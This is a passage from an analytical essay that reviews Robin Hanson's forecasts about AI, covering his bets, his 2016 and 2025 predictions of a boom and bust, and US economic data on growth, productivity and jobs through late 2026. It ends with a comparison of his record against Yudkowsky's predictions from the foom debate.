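The bet grew out of Hanson's review of *The Economic Singularity*, in which Calum Chace argues that within a few decades most people will be unable to earn a living by working. Chace's book quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2015 that he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Hanson disagreed and offered to bet $5,000 against Chace's $100, odds of 50 to 1, that "full human level common sense AI" would not arrive within ten years. Chace accepted in the review's comments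 and suggested David Wood as judge. The deadline was 23 July 2026, fourteen months after the end of Hinton's decade.

The stakes show how confident Hanson was. If *p* is the chance that machines have common sense by the deadline, he wins $100 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $5,000 with probability *p*. He profits on average only if

100 × (1 − *p*) > 5,000 × *p*,

which means that *p* must be below 100/5,100, or about 2 percent. Someone who makes 51 such bets with a true chance of exactly 1 in 51 should expect to lose one of them, so a single loss would not prove that the odds were foolish. It would still count heavily against them. If machines did get common sense in time, a forecaster who had put the chance at 20 percent gave what happened ten times the probability that Hanson did.

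But the two men described different things. Chace defined common sense as a mental model that predicts the results of actions, and wrote that it falls "a long way short" of artificial general intelligence. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers in Hanson's poll. In the example, someone throws a chair from a stage into an audience. A person can predict that people will raise their hands to protect themselves, that the chair will probably do some damage and that the audience will be upset, but a machine without common sense could predict almost none of this.

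Hanson's phrase, "full human level", sets a higher bar. He repeated it in the comments and expected the outcome to be clear enough for the two of them to settle the bet on their honor. One reader immediately pointed out that the phrase could set a much stricter standard than Hinton had in mind. Chace seems to have understood the bet to be about Hinton's prediction, since he described it to Hanson as a bet against Hinton's judgment.

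By Chace's description, machines have common sense. His test was whether a machine can predict what an action will lead to, and current language models usually can in everyday situations. They easily predict what happens when a chair lands in an audience, and how the result would change if the chair were made of foam or the hall were empty. They would meet this test even if they only repeated patterns from human writing and had no real model of the world.

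The result is less clear by Hanson's wording. Models still fell short on Mitchell's picture puzzles and Hong's office tasks, though some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill or experience rather than a lack of common sense. A judge who takes the word "full" seriously could reasonably rule that no machine had reached that level by July 2026.

A more concrete test could have avoided this problem. In *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?* (2016), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire sided with Chace at 50 to 1, although he thought nobody knew how to give machines common sense. He reasoned that the industry had a strong incentive to try, and that deep learning had shown software can work without anyone understanding how. He suggested testing whether a program could play a wide variety of new video games competently within minutes, without instructions and without first practicing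 on thousands of games. He thought a program that passed would have an interesting kind of common sense, even if the games were simple and it played no better than a five-year-old. Lemire also mentioned the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a machine has to use knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since largely mastered it, but he already suspected that it tested language more than common sense.

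None of Chace, Hanson and Wood appears to have announced a ruling or a payment by early December 2026. Chace's page about the bet still showed no result on 16 August, more than three weeks after the deadline. Hanson should pay the $5,000 if Wood goes by Chace's description, but he has a good case for keeping it if Wood goes by Hanson's phrase. Even so, the result is much closer than one would expect from a forecaster who put the chance below 2 percent.

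### His other bets

Hanson has made or offered bets about AI since at least 2014. The table lists the bets that someone accepted. The third column shows the chance of losing at which he would break even.

| What Hanson bet against | Stakes | Break-even chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US income falls below 40% by 2025 | His $1,200 against $100 | 7.7% | Won |
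| Computer hardware exceeds 5% of the US economy by 2025 | 20 to 1, for $50 | 4.8% | Very probably won |
| Machines have common sense by 23 July 2026 | His $5,000 against $100 | 2.0% | No known ruling |
| GPT models earn $1 billion or more before 2025 | Not public | Unknown | Lost, on OpenAI's revenue |
| AI not derived from emulations dominates first (Joshua Fox) | $3,000 each, adjusted for stock returns | 50% | Open |
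| De novo AI reaches general intelligence before ems arrive (Matthew Barnett) | Not public | Unknown | Open |

The two oldest bets come from *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014). Hanson reasoned that if software were about to take over many more jobs, companies would need far more computers to run it. Computer and electronics hardware had fallen from 2.3 percent of the US economy in 1997 to 1.56 percent in 2012, and he bet that it would not exceed 5 percent by 2025. He also bet the blogger Chris Hallquist that workers' share of national income would not fall below 40 percent. On 1 January 2025 he wrote that he had won but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found".

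These wins are weak evidence about whether AI progress is slow, because Hanson would have lost only if the economy had changed enormously. Workers' share of income had fallen from 64 to 58 percent over the previous decade, which he called a clear break from earlier trends. For him to lose, it had to fall three times as far over the next decade. The hardware share had to more than triple. Many people who expected rapid AI progress would also have bet against changes that large by 2025.

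He also offered 10-to-1 odds that no more than 200,000 Americans a year would graduate in computer science by 2025, compared with 43,000 in 2010, and 8-to-1 odds that computer science and engineering together would make up no more than 15 percent of majors. He recorded no takers for either bet. When he offered Chace the common-sense bet, he also said he was happy to bet on whether AI would have a "profound" effect on the job market, but Chace accepted only the first bet.

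Hanson bet that OpenAI's GPT line of models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, a threshold that one successful product could reach. These terms appear in the title of *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. When the question closed, forecasters gave him a 0.1 percent chance of winning. The question doesn't include the other bettor's name or the stakes.

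OpenAI's revenue shows why they were so sure. Its annualized revenue was $1 billion in August 2023, $2 billion in February 2024 and $3.4 billion in June 2024, according to the background to *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?*, a prediction market question. Even if that rate had stayed flat between those dates, the company would have taken in about $0.5 billion by February and another $0.7 billion by June. Its total therefore passed $1 billion about six months before the deadline, and nearly all of its revenue came from GPT models.

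Two more bets concern whether emulations or other AI will come first. Hanson's bet with Joshua Fox will be settled when machines of at least human-level intelligence first control more computing power than people do, counting the computing done by human brains. Hanson wins if AI derived from human brain emulations is ahead at that point. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund at the start of the bet is worth by then. For mixed cases, they agreed to ask whether the leading AI is closer to a copy of the cell connections in one person's brain or to the general algorithms that appear in AI journals. Language models are clearly closer to the algorithms, so Fox would win if they dominate first.

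Hanson accepted even odds against Fox, so he must have thought his side had at least a 50 percent chance. He made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett, who posted it on Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In the fall of 2024, 71 forecasters there together put Hanson's chance of winning at 3 percent. If his chance against Fox is the same, he should expect to lose, on average, 94 cents for every dollar he staked.

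In 2017 he also offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on what a survey about characters such as ems would find, which doesn't depend on when ems arrive. Bryan Caplan thought the offer was aimed at him and declined it on Econlib (2017), partly because he gave little weight to any one academic paper on such a strange topic.

### Why he thought the boom would bust

*This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, from December 2016, begins with an analogy about pipes. An invention that makes all pipes cheaper could save much of what the world spends on them. An invention that improves only the largest pipes allows dramatic demonstrations but saves much less, because most of the value of pipes comes from small ones. Hanson thought deep learning was similarly limited, useful mainly on the largest prediction problems, where firms have plenty of data and skilled staff.

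He based this on what he had heard from people who worked with business data. In his most popular tweet at the time, he quoted an expert as saying that most firms that think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is a simple, old method that fits a straight line to past figures, for example to predict a shop's sales from its spending on advertising. Hanson had heard that most attempts to use deep learning produced less value than the old methods, and that firms were neglecting the basic work of deciding what to predict and cleaning their data.

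Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson argued that a technology that powerful would create value worth a substantial share of the world economy, and that the companies supplying it would earn a similar share. If deep learning were about to transform the economy, he reasoned, there should already be huge new revenue in many industries, and share prices in the field should be rising much faster than they were. He saw neither, so he concluded that the boom had to end soon insofar as it rested on hopes of remaking the economy in two decades.

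Hanson granted that there would be exceptions and thought self-driving cars might be one. But he wrote that even if they replaced most drivers within a few decades, automation would still be within its historical range. Another ten occupations of that size would have to be automated in the same period before anyone could clearly say that this time was different.

### The market since 2016

Hanson may have been right about what most firms needed in 2016, but he wrongly assumed that each firm would have to apply the new methods to its own data. Companies such as OpenAI train one very large model and rent it to anyone, so a small business needs neither a large dataset nor a machine learning team. In terms of his analogy, they built one huge pipe and sold water from it to millions of small customers. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by March 2025, and that OpenAI's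 paying business users rose from 2 million to 3 million between February and June.

That brought OpenAI's annual revenue to $10 billion by June 2025. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives later figures in its comments. OpenAI's revenue was running at $20 billion a year or more in early 2026, at least twenty times its level in August 2023. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion a year in January 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Both companies had already earned so much that year that their revenue could no longer fall below the thresholds for a crash, so one bettor asked the other to pay up ten months early.

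*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares this growth with that of other fast-growing software companies. Once those companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled their revenue in 2025, when they were already earning billions, which is close to unprecedented.

The lack of profits is a better argument for a coming bust. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model. Running its models for users cost about $4 billion and paying staff cost about $1 billion, which left about $1 billion for all other costs. A company in that position depends on investors to keep funding it. If they stopped, AI spending could collapse even while customers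 kept paying.

Share prices have also gone against Hanson's prediction. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, were worth more than fifty times as much at the end of 2025 as when he wrote the essay in 2016. They lost over half their value in late 2018 and again in 2022, partly because of weak sales to video gamers and cryptocurrency miners, and recovered both times. Even a 90 percent fall from their price at the end of 2025 would have left them worth more than five times as much as in 2016.

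In 2025, Hanson again predicted a bust. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* describes four cycles since 1900 in which the stock market and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell together, with booms ending around 1929, 1973, 2000 "and soon". So by his own count, the bust he thought was near in 2016 had not happened by 2025, and it still had not happened by early December 2026. The earlier booms ended 44 and 27 years apart, which is too irregular to show when this one will end. If it ends in 2027, the 2016 forecast will have been more than ten years early, though the 2025 one will look good.

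He also treats the market differently in the two essays. In 2016, he cited share prices, which had not risen much, as evidence that AI would not transform the economy soon. By that reasoning, the later surge is at least some evidence that it will, yet in 2025 he saw a stock boom as a sign that a bust was near. Prices can rise before a transformation or before a bust, so the surge is only weak evidence. One of his readers took a middle view in 2025. With OpenAI worth $300 billion and other private AI companies perhaps $200 billion together, he thought investors expected AI to be important but not to bring an industrial revolution within ten years.

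Hanson claimed that deep learning could not remake the world economy within two decades, a period that ends in 2036. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $34 billion a year, or roughly 0.03 percent of a world economy of about $110 trillion. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach a tenth of today's world economy in just over five years. If it grew that fast at first but its growth slowed by a third with each doubling, as at the most durable ordinary software companies, it would take more than twenty years to get there, and Hanson would be right about the two decades but wrong that the boom would bust.

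## Has AI changed the economy as slowly as he said it would?

So far, AI has changed the economy as slowly as Hanson said it would. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, US growth, productivity and unemployment were all within their usual ranges. But Hanson expects large economic changes to take decades, and he made this forecast in an essay less than two years ago.

### Why he expects a delay of decades

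In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson compares AI with the internet in the late 1990s, when many people said a new economy had made the old rules obsolete. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian argued in *Information Rules* that old economic principles explained much of what was happening. Other economists pointed out that earlier general purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, had taken decades to have a large effect. Hanson thinks these economists were basically right about the internet, and he expects the same of AI.

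The delay comes from firms having to reorganize their work and build complementary capital after they buy the technology. Complementary capital is whatever else they need to profit from it, such as trained staff and suitable buildings. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to each machine. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the large gains came only after owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out new factories around the flow of work. US manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

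An insurance company could have its clerks drafting letters with a chatbot within a week. Having AI settle most claims would take much longer, because the company would have to clean up its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulators.

In his essay, Hanson quotes the management researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to take effect faster than earlier technologies because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in plain language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. The early evidence fits both views. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years, but in mid-2025 US Census Bureau surveys, only about one firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services.

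Hanson had made a different argument for slow job losses in 2014. Machines must reach a certain level of ability to displace people from a given job, and he supposed that these levels are spread fairly evenly over many factors of ten. Steady exponential progress would then displace only a small share of workers each decade. If the levels span 20 factors of ten and machines improve tenfold every ten years, they displace people from 5 percent of jobs per decade. But if machines improve tenfold every year, they displace people from half of all jobs in a decade. METR's time horizon has recently grown about that fast, though it mostly measures software tasks. His 2014 argument therefore depends on slow AI progress, while the argument from reorganization could hold even if AI progresses quickly.

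### What would count as a noticeable effect?

Hanson's test is whether AI has "noticeable effects on key GDP growth or workforce participation stats". When a reader suggested a wager on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, he answered, "I'd bet that they won't go far out of the usual ranges." Neither set any numbers for the wager.

The test is weak for moderate effects because growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose the typical variation is 1.5 percentage points and AI adds half a point a year. An economist would need about 36 years of data for the effect to be twice its standard error. By the same standard, an extra 2.5 points a year would show up within two years. Half a point a year for 20 years would make the country about 10 percent richer, yet Hanson could still say that nothing noticeable had happened. He is more clearly wrong only if AI raises growth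 by several points or puts millions of people out of work.

### The study of automation from 1999 to 2019

Hanson also tested the claim that an automation revolution had already started. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used O*NET, a US government database that rates occupations on hundreds of features. They collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for what best predicted the reported levels of automation. *Economics Letters* published a shorter version in 2020.

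They measured each set of predictors by its R², the share of the variation between jobs that it accounts for. Pay, employment and two existing measures of vulnerability to automation together gave an R² of about 0.15. The 25 best O*NET features gave about 0.55, and adding the other measures barely raised it. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, and another of the 25 was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Such features describe conventional machinery rather than AI.

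If a new kind of automation had been spreading, the features that predict how automated a job is should have changed, but Scholl and Hanson found no such change. They also found no significant rise in the average level of automation, and jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or employment. Of the six such effects they tested, only one was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment grows with automation. Jobs had become easier to automate over the two decades, enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson attributes this to machines having taken over neighboring tasks.

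An important weakness of the study, which Hanson describes in his post *Automation*, is that experts' standards may have drifted. If "highly automated" meant more to an expert in 2019 than in 1999, automation could have increased greatly while the ratings stayed the same. With fewer than two reports per job over 20 years, the data could also easily miss a sudden change near the end. And an average over all jobs can hide large changes in a few. Hanson grants in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that there may be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots.

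The study is good evidence against claims made around 2013 that deep learning was already transforming work. It cannot show much about language models, because its data end three years before ChatGPT. In May 2025 Hanson added a note that, according to Scholl, five more years of data, which extend the study to about 2024, barely change the results. But if Hanson is right that firms need decades to reorganize, 2024 was too early for language models to show up in such data. People who expect a surge around 2030 would also have predicted no change by 2024.

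### US growth and employment in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast, but single quarters are a poor guide. In 2025, growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The figure for the third quarter of 2026 also rose by 0.9 percentage points between its first and second estimates. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

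Productivity, or output per hour worked, should respond to AI more directly. It rose at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, well above normal, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6 and 2.1 percent figures came out before GDP was revised upward, so the final ones may be somewhat higher.

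| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annualized | 4.3% (third quarter of 2026) | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Productivity growth over a year | 2.1% (to the third quarter of 2026) | About 2.1% a year on average since 1947 |
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | About 5.7% on average since 1948 |
| Workforce participation | 61.8% (November 2026) | A peak of 67.3% in 2000 |
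| People aged 25 to 54 in work | 80.7% (November 2026) | A record of 81.9% in 2000 |

Labor force participation is the one measure that looks unusual. At 61.8 percent, it is the lowest since the 1970s, apart from the pandemic years. This doesn't show that Hanson was wrong, because most of the fall since 2000 happened before language models existed, as baby boomers began to retire. Among people aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for full-time study and too young to retire, the share in work is only about a percentage point below its record high.

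Recent job figures are also easy to misread, because weak job growth can be due to a lack of new workers rather than AI. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected an increase of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

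Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force shrank by a million over the past year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains why that is probably wrong. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its figures to new population estimates but does not revise earlier months, so the series jumps. An experimental series that removes the jump shows the labor force growing by 337,000. The same problem affects comparisons of participation before and after January 2026.

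Spending on AI may already be visible in GDP, however. The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year. Rainey also credits AI investment with helping factories add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, and faster investment was one of the main reasons growth picked up in the third quarter. If building data centers counts as an effect of AI on growth, Hanson's forecast looked doubtful almost as soon as he made it.

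But Furman's figure overstates the effect. The United States imports much of this equipment, and imports are subtracted from GDP. Without the AI boom, some of the money would also have gone into other investments. The construction boom is weak evidence against Hanson because his argument is about the value that firms get from using a technology. A country can spend heavily on railways for years before anyone knows whether they will be profitable.

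### Young workers and programmers

The clearest signs of job losses are among young workers in a few occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, draws on the payroll records of millions of Americans. It reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of software developers that age had fallen by nearly 20 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were largest where AI mostly does tasks for people instead of helping people do them.

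Other studies from 2025 found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time, but the researchers ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 percent. The Yale Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT came out with how fast it changed in the early years of computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the internet years, but the change had started before ChatGPT's release.

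These results can all be true. An employer who needs fewer beginners can stop hiring them without firing anyone, so an average over all workers barely moves. The standard measure of people aged 25 to 54 in work is especially unlikely to show this, because it leaves out nearly everyone in the Stanford study's youngest group. AI is also only one possible cause. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just after software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and beginners usually suffer first when hiring slows. The Stanford team's comparison within firms weakens this explanation, but a firm that over-hired programmers could still have cut them while keeping its other staff.

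Even very large job losses in one occupation would barely change national economic figures. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts the number of US software engineering jobs at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000. If half of those jobs disappeared and none of the engineers found other work, unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point. The salaries for all 1.7 million jobs add up to less than 1 percent of GDP. Hanson's forecast for the whole economy could therefore still come true even if programming changed completely.

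Epoch AI's essay also describes how slowly AI's abilities affect the economy. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched experts on a test of realistic tasks from many occupations, but the economic effects were still "muted". The author then tried to get AI to do three tasks from his own job. One AI agent rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of the results were wrong. Another copied an article into a web publishing tool but made up the footnotes. For each task, he estimated a date by which AI would have a 50% chance of managing it, and these dates ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. He expected to keep his job for some years after that, because he would switch to work that AI still did badly.

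Newer models do better, but when AI takes over one part of a job, the remaining parts still limit how much gets done. Economists base their main argument for slow growth on this limit.

### The argument from weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices (large tables of numbers) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the links. Jones still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

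The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose some tasks account for a share *s* of all spending, and machines then supply those tasks without limit while everything else stays the same. Total output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *ρ* is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can replace another. The further *ρ* is below zero, the tighter the bottlenecks. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so with *ρ* = −1, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The last column of the table uses −0.65, the default value in a growth model from Epoch AI.

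| Share of the economy in unlimited supply | Output multiplied by (*ρ* = −1) | Output multiplied by (*ρ* = −0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 35 |
| 99% | 100 | About 1,200 |

In the formula, most of the gains from automation come near the end, when few bottlenecks remain, so even great progress in one field can leave GDP almost unchanged. But with *ρ* = −1, automating just half the economy would double output, which would add nearly five points a year to growth if it took 15 years. The formula also understates the gains, because people who no longer do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. This argument therefore supports Hanson only if AI takes over well under half of the economy in the next two decades.

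Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a more detailed model to US history. They found that machines' productivity on any given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so an economy gains by moving tasks from workers to machines. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton economics webinar series, their results show that automation accounts for about half of past growth and that AI may bring explosive growth, but about 75 years later because of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040. Spread over 14 years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in GDP.

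Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent a year would require five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, not on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone has the money to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
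- AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

If each of these five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent. They are probably not independent, since an AI that automates research would also help automate other work, so the chance is higher than that. Still, anyone who expects explosive growth has to defend all five, and a capable enough AI would make only some of them true.

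Moll and Imas support Hanson less than they first seem to. They call growth of 4 to 5 percent a "much more reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years than double digits, but they point out that it would double incomes in about 15 years. It would also be more than twice the current US trend of about 2 percent. If such growth lasted several years and economists could trace it to AI, Hanson's forecast would have failed, even though Moll and Imas would have been right to reject the predictions of 10 or 30 percent common among people who work in AI.

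### Could AI do the reorganizing itself?

People who expect AI to change the economy faster doubt that the history of steam and electricity is a good guide, because a capable AI, unlike a steam engine, might plan a firm's reorganization, write the software and train the staff. When a reader made this point in a comment on the 2025 essay, Hanson replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task of reorg work anytime soon".

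Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a fuller economic case that AI able to broadly replace human workers could plausibly make growth ten times faster. They give three reasons. First, higher output does not by itself increase the human population, but a richer economy can build more AI workers, which produce more output and more ideas. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks in a short time would itself cause a large jump in output. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This is a modest conclusion, because the counterarguments could still make explosive growth unlikely.

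Peter McCluskey answers Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In the fastest scenario in Jones's paper with Tonetti, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for. In the model in Epoch AI's *ai and explosive growth redux*, growth passes 30 percent once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks, and tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a big acceleration. But the model also predicts such an acceleration in its first five simulated years, which Epoch AI considers too aggressive to be plausible.

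The evidence from real firms is mixed. At Anthropic, AI already speeds up research considerably, as METR found, so at least one company has reorganized its work around AI within a few years. But Anthropic makes the technology, its staff are experts in it, and most of its work is on computers, none of which is true of a hospital or a building firm. Models still fell short on Hong's office tasks, and redesigning a firm is harder than most office work because it means dealing with managers who may lose their positions. Hanson's reply to his reader has held up so far, but AI is improving quickly enough that this may soon change.

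New companies could also shorten the delay. An insurer that starts in 2027 with AI handling its claims has no old procedures to replace, and it could take customers from older firms before they reorganize. It would still need licenses, capital and customers' trust, so competition could more easily cut the delay from forty years to fifteen than to three.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that economic models will not settle the disagreement, because the same model can produce explosive or ordinary growth, depending on its assumptions. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and forecasters with excellent records how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The forecasters' median answer was 5 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. Participants could earn rewards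 for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. Even so, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and came no closer to agreement.

### The growth bet as a dated test

In August 2026, Moll's side and MacAskill's side made a bet that sets a deadline for one version of this dispute. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the required 15 percent rise in US GDP per person counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not qualify. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. MacAskill's side wins as soon as official figures show a quarter that meets these terms. Otherwise, Moll's side wins in early 2034, when the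 estimate for the last quarter of 2033 comes out.

The bet's break-even chance of 20 percent is close to the 25 percent that the AI experts gave in 2022, but their forecast ran until 2100, and the bet allows just over seven years.

If MacAskill's side wins the bet, Hanson's forecast has failed by a wide margin. If Moll's side wins, we will learn little about the forecast, because Moll's side would win even if growth rose to 14 percent a year. Someone who expects AI to double growth in the 2030s should bet on Moll, and so should someone who expects it to have no effect before 2045.

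A fairer test of Hanson would use a much lower threshold, such as average US growth above 4 percent over five years. The United States last grew that fast from 1996 to 2000, during the internet boom. Economists would then have to decide how much of the growth came from AI, which would be hard if much of it came from building data centers. For jobs, they could use the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work, which is less affected by retirement than overall labor force participation. They could add a separate measure for people in their early twenties.

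### Could a falling population stop innovation before AI arrives?

Hanson's 2025 essay also gives a less familiar reason why transformative AI might come late. He thinks we will probably get it eventually, but "might not get there before an innovation pause due to population fall". Birth rates are below replacement level in most of the world. A shrinking population could innovate less, because it has fewer people to produce ideas and smaller markets to reward them. Charles Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that in standard models of growth through ideas, living standards stop rising if the population keeps shrinking.

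This matters for AI if the world population peaks before human-level AI arrives. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population will peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. A 2020 forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, put the peak at 2064. Human-level AI by 2050 would come before either date. Hanson's median estimate of roughly 2150 is about 66 years after the UN's date and 86 years after the institute's, so the danger is real on his own timeline.

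To see how large it is, suppose that innovation is proportional to population, and that the population stays level until its peak and then shrinks by 1 percent a year. A lasting average of about 1.5 children per woman would give a decline of roughly that speed. After *t* years of decline, people have produced as much innovation as

100 × (1 − e^(−0.01*t*))

years at the peak rate. This total never reaches 100, no matter how long the decline lasts.

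Reaching human-level AI in 2150 would take 124 years of progress at a constant rate from 2026. If the population peaks in 2084, the first 58 years of that progress would be completed on time, but the other 66 would take 108 years, moving the date to about 2192. If it peaks in 2064, the date moves to about 2260. In 2017 Hanson thought AI without emulation would take at least two centuries. Two centuries would leave 133 years' worth of progress to make after a 2084 peak, and a population that kept shrinking at this rate would never complete it.

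The population argument is therefore serious only for people who already accept a very long timeline, and it gives no independent reason to expect one. It also assumes that people do nearly all the research. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research suggests that machines can replace some of the missing researchers long before they reach human level. Governments could also educate a larger share of children, and more of those children could go into research.

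Hanson could reply that population decline will hurt innovation before the world population peaks, because countries that do much of the research will shrink first. China's population has been falling since 2022. Berger expects the US labor force to start shrinking too unless immigration policy changes. But a shortage of workers makes automation more profitable, so firms that can't find workers may reorganize around AI faster than firms reorganized around electricity.

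## How do critics and defenders judge the record?

Critics and defenders of Hanson mostly agree about what has happened in AI but disagree about which of his predictions to count. The fullest published scoring, from 2023, found that he had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky. His advantage came from predictions about how people would build AI, but he lost to Yudkowsky on the two questions closest to his forecasts of slow AI progress and emulation first.

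### The 2023 scoring

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its predictions only from the collected foom debate, to avoid picking out either man's best or worst statements. The collection has about 700 pages, written between 2008 and 2013, and includes a live debate from 2011. The author mostly kept claims that came up several times and on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each claim, the author asked whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky.

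| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, emulation or other AI? | Emulation, by a small margin | Other AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once their designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
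| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | No | Largely | Undecided |
| Will simple designs work across many subjects? | Expected many small insights | Expected a few deep ones | Depends on the reading |

Hanson won both questions about sharing because AI designs converged. In 2008, AI projects had little in common, and Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs of the same design would each form concepts that meant nothing to the other. Hanson reasoned from the history of technology, in which inventors try many versions of a new device, such as steam-powered cars, until one becomes standard and makers can build on each other's work. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, a neural network design that handles text, speech and images, so an improvement to it helps in all three.

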